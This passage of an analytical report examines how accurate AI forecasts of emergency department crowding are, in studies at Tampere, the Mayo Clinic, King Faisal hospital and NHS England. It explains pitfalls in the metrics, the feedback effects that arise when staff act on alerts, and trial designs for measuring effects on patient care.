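so the lead over the baseline shrinks from 4 patients to 3.4. It would shrink further if the failures tended to come on days that are hard to forecast from last week's count.

The best version at Tampere predicted occupancy with an MAE of 10.2 patients. The paper also reports an RMSE of 176.59, which is hard to believe because occupancy never exceeded 107. That figure is probably the mean squared error, which would make the RMSE about 13.3.

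The team's main interest was in warnings of crowding. They set the limit at 88 patients, the level that the busiest quarter of days reached at their peak. Only about 3% of hours were that busy. The AUCs below are the ranges across the three versions of the model:

| Forecast | AUC |
|---|---|
| Crowding one hour ahead, all hours pooled | 0.94 |
| Crowding 24 hours ahead, all hours pooled | 0.75–0.79 |
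| Any crowding in the next 24 hours, forecast at midnight | 0.50–0.52 |
| The same, forecast at 8 a.m. | 0.53–0.70 |
| The same, forecast at 1 p.m. | 0.74–0.84 |
| The same, forecast at 3 p.m. | 0.87–0.90 |
| The same, forecast at 9 p.m. | 0.59–0.63 |

The software could not predict at midnight whether the coming day would be crowded, but it could by 3 p.m. because the department was already filling up. Its score fell in the evening, when the next peak was nearly a day away.

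### How pooling the hours of the day raises a score

The AUC is 0.79 for forecasts 24 hours ahead but about 0.5 for the coming day because the higher score pools all the hours of the day. In the study's breakdown by hour, crowding occurred only from 3 p.m. to midnight, or 10 of the 24 hourly readings.

Suppose a rule ignores the state of the hospital and labels those 10 hours high risk and the other 14 low risk. Its AUC follows from comparing a random crowded hour with a random uncrowded one:

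1. The crowded hour is always labelled high risk.
2. About 60% of uncrowded hours are labelled low risk, so the rule ranks these pairs correctly.
3. The other 40% are also labelled high risk, and each of these ties counts as half.

The AUC is therefore $0.6+0.5\times0.4=0.8$. A forecast based only on the time of day can match the software's best score for 24 hours ahead, although it is the same every day. Staff already know that 6 p.m. is busier than 4 a.m., but they need to know whether this evening will be worse than usual.

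A fairer test compares forecasts for the same hour on different days. Tuominen and colleagues report such figures for one version of their model. Its pooled AUC for forecasts ten hours ahead was 0.90, but when it forecast at 8 a.m. whether 6 p.m. would be crowded, the AUC was only 0.66. These hourly figures are rough, because even at 6 p.m., the most common time for crowding, the study had only about 20 crowded hours. For forecasts one hour ahead, the AUC was at least 0.90 at every hour when crowding occurred, so these forecasts did provide information beyond the time of day.

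### Alerts that staff can see

A forecast at 1 p.m. gives Tampere about five hours before the usual peak. Under the hospital's existing crowding protocol, the supervising doctor calls in more staff and follow-up care facilities must take patients beyond their normal capacity. Tuominen and colleagues want to start these measures before the department fills up. But Vural and colleagues warn in *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2025) that even six hours may be too short to find extra staff, especially at night or at weekends. A 1 p.m. forecast could therefore leave enough time to move patients out but not to bring in more nurses.

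Nurse staffing usually involves two decisions. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (2025) describes a base schedule, which managers set weeks ahead, and "surge" nurses, whom they call in at short notice for higher pay. A 12-hour forecast can help only with the decision to call in surge nurses.

Jones and colleagues showed their waiting-room forecasts to staff at the Mayo Clinic on a dashboard that updated hourly from 18 May to 26 August 2025, about 2,400 hours. The system also emailed the department's leaders when the probability of red status passed a limit. The researchers first set this limit at 0.5, then raised it to 0.8 to reduce false alarms.

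The main text of the article, published in April 2026, gives no accuracy figure for the live period. It reports only that performance "remained stable relative to internal validation", so the headline accuracy of 68% to 70% comes from earlier records. The live period also did not include a winter. Staff used the alerts when deciding how to move resources, but the researchers did not measure the effect on waits or staffing, or report how often an alert led to action.

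The model's lead over its baseline also looks larger than it is. The baseline, which assumes that the current status will last, was right only 30.1% of the time. Always predicting "green" would have been right about 49% of the time, based on the share of green hours over the full period. Jones and colleagues take the 30.1% as a sign that conditions are volatile, but a regular daily cycle could produce it too. If the waiting room is green every morning and yellow every afternoon, using the 8 a.m. status as the forecast for 4 p.m. is always wrong, even though the pattern is perfectly predictable. A better baseline would predict the usual status for that hour and weekday.

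Accuracy is a poor guide to the alerts, because a model that always predicts "green" can be accurate without ever warning anyone. In the researchers' tests eight hours ahead, one version of the model identified 30% of red hours, and giving those hours three times the weight raised this to 63%. If the live model resembled the first version, its alerts could have caught at most 30% of red hours, because they required a red probability above 0.8 and the model labels any such hour red. Jones and colleagues accepted more missed surges so that leaders would trust the alerts.

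In the Dutch study, Schippers and colleagues made the opposite choice, setting a limit that caught 85% of the times when the hospital was about to restrict ambulance arrivals. Only 17% of the resulting warnings were right, and the published figures imply that the alarm would have been on about 58% of the time, so staff would probably soon learn to ignore it.

### How acting on a forecast changes the data

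Alerts become harder to score once staff respond to them. Suppose Eastbrook's system sends 100 alerts for a surge in boarding patients, and 60 would have been right if nobody had acted. Staff respond to every alert and prevent half of those 60 surges. Only 30 alerts are then followed by a surge, so the measured precision (the share of alerts that come true) falls from 60% to 30%. A much worse system, whose alerts were right 30 times in 100 and changed nothing, would get the same score.

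The share of surges caught also falls. If another 20 surges come without an alert, the system would have caught 60 of 80 (75%) if no one had acted. After the action, the records show 30 of 50 (60%).

Measured precision can rise because staff start ignoring alerts. If they act on a random 40 of the 100 alerts, they prevent 12 surges and measured precision is 48%. The hospital therefore needs to record who opened each alert, what they did, and, if they did nothing, whether they disbelieved the forecast or had no spare bed or nurse.

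*Participatory design research for the development of real-time simulation models in healthcare* treats this loop as a normal part of live simulation, because decisions based on the output change the hospital and then appear in its data. It can cause trouble when the analyst refits the model. At Eastbrook, the records show that surges followed 30% of alerts in cases where the risk of a surge would have been 60% without action. A model refitted to those records will estimate the risk at 30%. If the system sends alerts only above 50%, it will stop sending them for these cases, staff will stop acting and the surges will return.

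These effects are usually larger for occupancy than for arrivals, because staff have more control over how long patients stay than over how many come. If a warning leads Eastbrook's staff to cut the average stay from 4 hours to 3.5, average occupancy falls from about 33 patients to 29. The occupancy forecast then looks 4 patients too high, but the forecast of 200 arrivals is still right. Arrivals change if the hospital turns ambulances away or sends people with minor problems elsewhere. Tuominen and colleagues note that Nordic law does not allow a hospital to divert ambulances because of crowding.

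Feedback can also make a forecast come true. Schippers and colleagues defined crowding by the hospital's ambulance status, which a senior doctor or nurse sets. If that person restricts arrivals earlier than planned because of a warning, the warning will count as correct.

One remedy is to withhold a random share of the alerts and score the forecaster on those, but a hospital may not want to hide a warning of dangerous crowding, even for a test. A silent run before launch can still measure accuracy without the effect of staff responses, though that measurement becomes dated as demand changes.

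### Designs for measuring the effect on care

*AI as an intervention* argues that a medical AI system should be judged like a treatment, by what happens to patients. This requires estimating what would have happened without the system, and study designs differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

A before-and-after study uses the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the forecaster. Suppose a new triage process has been cutting Eastbrook's average wait by one minute a month. If that continues, the average for the year after the forecaster's launch will be 12 minutes lower than for the year before, even if the forecaster has no effect.

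An interrupted time-series study uses many measurements from before and after the launch to separate the effect from the existing trend:

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2A_t+\beta_3A_t(t-t_0)+\varepsilon_t$$

$y_t$ is the average wait in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the launch, and $A_t$ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The existing trend is $\beta_1$, the immediate change is $\beta_2$ and the change in trend is $\beta_3$. In the example, $\beta_1$ would be −1 and the other two would be about zero, so the analyst would correctly find no effect. The analyst also has to allow for the seasons and for correlation between nearby months.

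The estimate from this design can still include the effects of other changes in the same month, such as the opening of a new ward. A comparison hospital helps if those changes affect it too. If waits fall by 20 minutes at Eastbrook and by 12 at Westbrook, which has no forecaster, the estimated effect is 8 minutes. But a new ward only at Eastbrook would still distort the result.

In a stepped-wedge trial, several hospitals start using the forecaster in a random order, so that hospitals with and without it can be compared over the same months:

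| Hospitals | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without | With | With | With |
| Group B | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group C | Without | Without | Without | With |

The analyst can estimate the effect, $\theta$, from

$$y_{ij}=\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\theta X_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the average wait at hospital $i$ in period $j$, $\alpha_i$ allows for permanent differences between hospitals, $\gamma_j$ allows for changes that affect all of them in a period, and $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the hospital has the forecaster and 0 if not. Without $\gamma_j$, a general improvement over the year would look like a benefit, because most of the months with the forecaster come later.

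Hospitals can be easier to recruit because every one eventually gets the forecaster. In this example, though, no hospital has it from January to March and all have it from October to December, so the trial compares hospitals directly only in spring and summer. Starting the steps in autumn would provide a comparison in winter, when crowding is often worst. Neighbouring hospitals can also affect each other, for instance if Eastbrook responds to a warning by sending ambulances to Westbrook.

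A single hospital could randomise weeks, showing staff the forecasts in 26 weeks of the year and hiding them in the other 26. If the average wait varies by about 10 minutes from week to week, and the weeks are independent, the 95% interval for the effect is

$$\pm1.96\times10\times\sqrt{\tfrac1{26}+\tfrac1{26}}\approx\pm5.4\text{ minutes}.$$

A year of testing could therefore detect a 10-minute improvement but might miss a 3-minute one. Beds that staff free in one week may also help the next, which would make the effect look smaller. The weeks when the forecast is hidden also show how accurate the forecaster is when nobody is acting on it.

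Controlled trials of demand forecasts are very hard to find, and some of the evidence for a benefit comes from simulations instead. Schippers and colleagues cite one that used real arrival data, in which length of stay fell by 7%. A simulation can show that a forecast would be useful if staff responded as the programmer assumed, but how real staff would respond is one of the main uncertainties.

Researchers have used an interrupted time-series design to study a related intervention, the hospital command centre, where staff use live data to manage patient flow. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* notes that favourable early reports about these centres did not come from systematic studies.

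### The King Faisal hospital's 42% fall

The King Faisal Specialist Hospital and Research Centre (KFSH) in Riyadh runs a command centre that forecasts emergency demand. KFSH announced in a press release of 21 October 2026 that it was using AI to forecast demand 24 hours ahead, up from 12, and that the time from arrival to seeing a physician had fallen by about 42%. The English headline links the two with "as".

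The release also reports that total time in the department fell by about 30.5% and that the median wait for an inpatient bed fell by 75%, from more than 13 hours in 2023 to 3.2 hours in mid-2025. Daily visits rose by about 8.5% from 2022, so a drop in demand does not explain the shorter waits.

These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, and the hospital changed many things at once. In a release the day before, KFSH described technology as only part of the solution. The hospital had also begun to admit stable patients directly from outpatient clinics, discharge patients earlier in the morning, process discharge prescriptions faster and streamline its laboratory and radiology services. Any of these could shorten waits without a forecast. Direct admission also removes some patients from the emergency queue, so the median wait could change even if the remaining patients waited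 as long as before.

The dates raise further doubts. The 21 October release does not give the period for the 42% fall or the date when the 24-hour forecasts began. If the forecasts began after mid-2025, they cannot have caused the 75% fall in waits for a bed. The hospital, which also abbreviates its name to KFSHRC, announced that fall in September 2025 and credited it to a programme to redesign the whole patient journey (KFSHRC, 2025). In 2024 it had already reported a fall in bed waits from 32 hours to 6, which it credited to more than 300,000 interventions by the command centre (KFSHRC, 2024). The 2026 release gives the same number of interventions "to date", so at least one of its figures seems to be two years old.

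The waits may well have become much shorter, and the forecasts may have helped. To estimate how much they helped, the hospital would need to publish monthly waits from several years before the launch, the date of each change, and the figures for similar hospitals over the same period. It could also hide the 24-hour forecast in randomly chosen weeks while leaving the other changes in place.

### The NHS forecasting tool

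The NHS offers a demand forecaster to every hospital trust in England. According to NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), work on it began in April 2021 with the company Faculty, and NHS England has run it alone since April 2023. It uses past admissions, weather and bank holidays to forecast daily emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead, in total and by age group. NHS England added forecasts of attendances in October 2024. Users can see how close recent forecasts came to actual admissions, so each trust can keep checking the forecaster's accuracy in live use.

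In *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*, NHS England says the tool it developed with nine pilot trusts is about twice as accurate as a baseline model, which it does not identify. If demand is steady from week to week, even a perfect forecaster's error is only about 29% smaller than that of the same-weekday rule. Halving the error therefore suggests that the baseline was weaker than that rule or that demand was changing a lot.

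The government has made larger claims. Its press release of 28 December 2025, *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, describes the tool as already "speeding up treatment times for patients", though further down it presents shorter waits only as an eventual result. The only evidence in the release is usage figures and positive comments from managers. The tool had 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, an average of three to four per organisation. These figures don't measure how often anyone changed a rota because of a forecast.

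The release quotes the health minister Zubir Ahmed as hoping that such technology will "help slash A&E waits". A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Accident and Emergency Departments*, told Parliament that the department had made no formal assessment of how AI demand forecasts affect waiting times or staff workload, and that trusts should evaluate the tools they use. In a second answer that day, Ahmed said NHS England was carrying out an internal evaluation and that no formal independent one was planned. The internal evaluation had so far covered technical robustness, data quality and usability. It had not focused on waiting times because, Ahmed said, many things besides forecasting affect them. A comparison group could help account for those other factors, so the effect of forecasting could still be measured.

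The tool was part of a wider government programme of AI projects. The Government Digital Service's June 2026 review of that programme, *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme*, lists difficulty in showing value early on as a common problem but does not discuss the forecasting tool.

If the 50 organisations began using the tool at different times, NHS England could still learn from the rollout by comparing changes in their waits with changes at trusts that had not yet started. This would be weaker evidence than a stepped-wedge trial, because the organisations chose when to start, and those that started early may have been improving faster anyway. If some trusts have yet to adopt the tool, NHS England could offer them training and support in a random order, with some start dates in winter.
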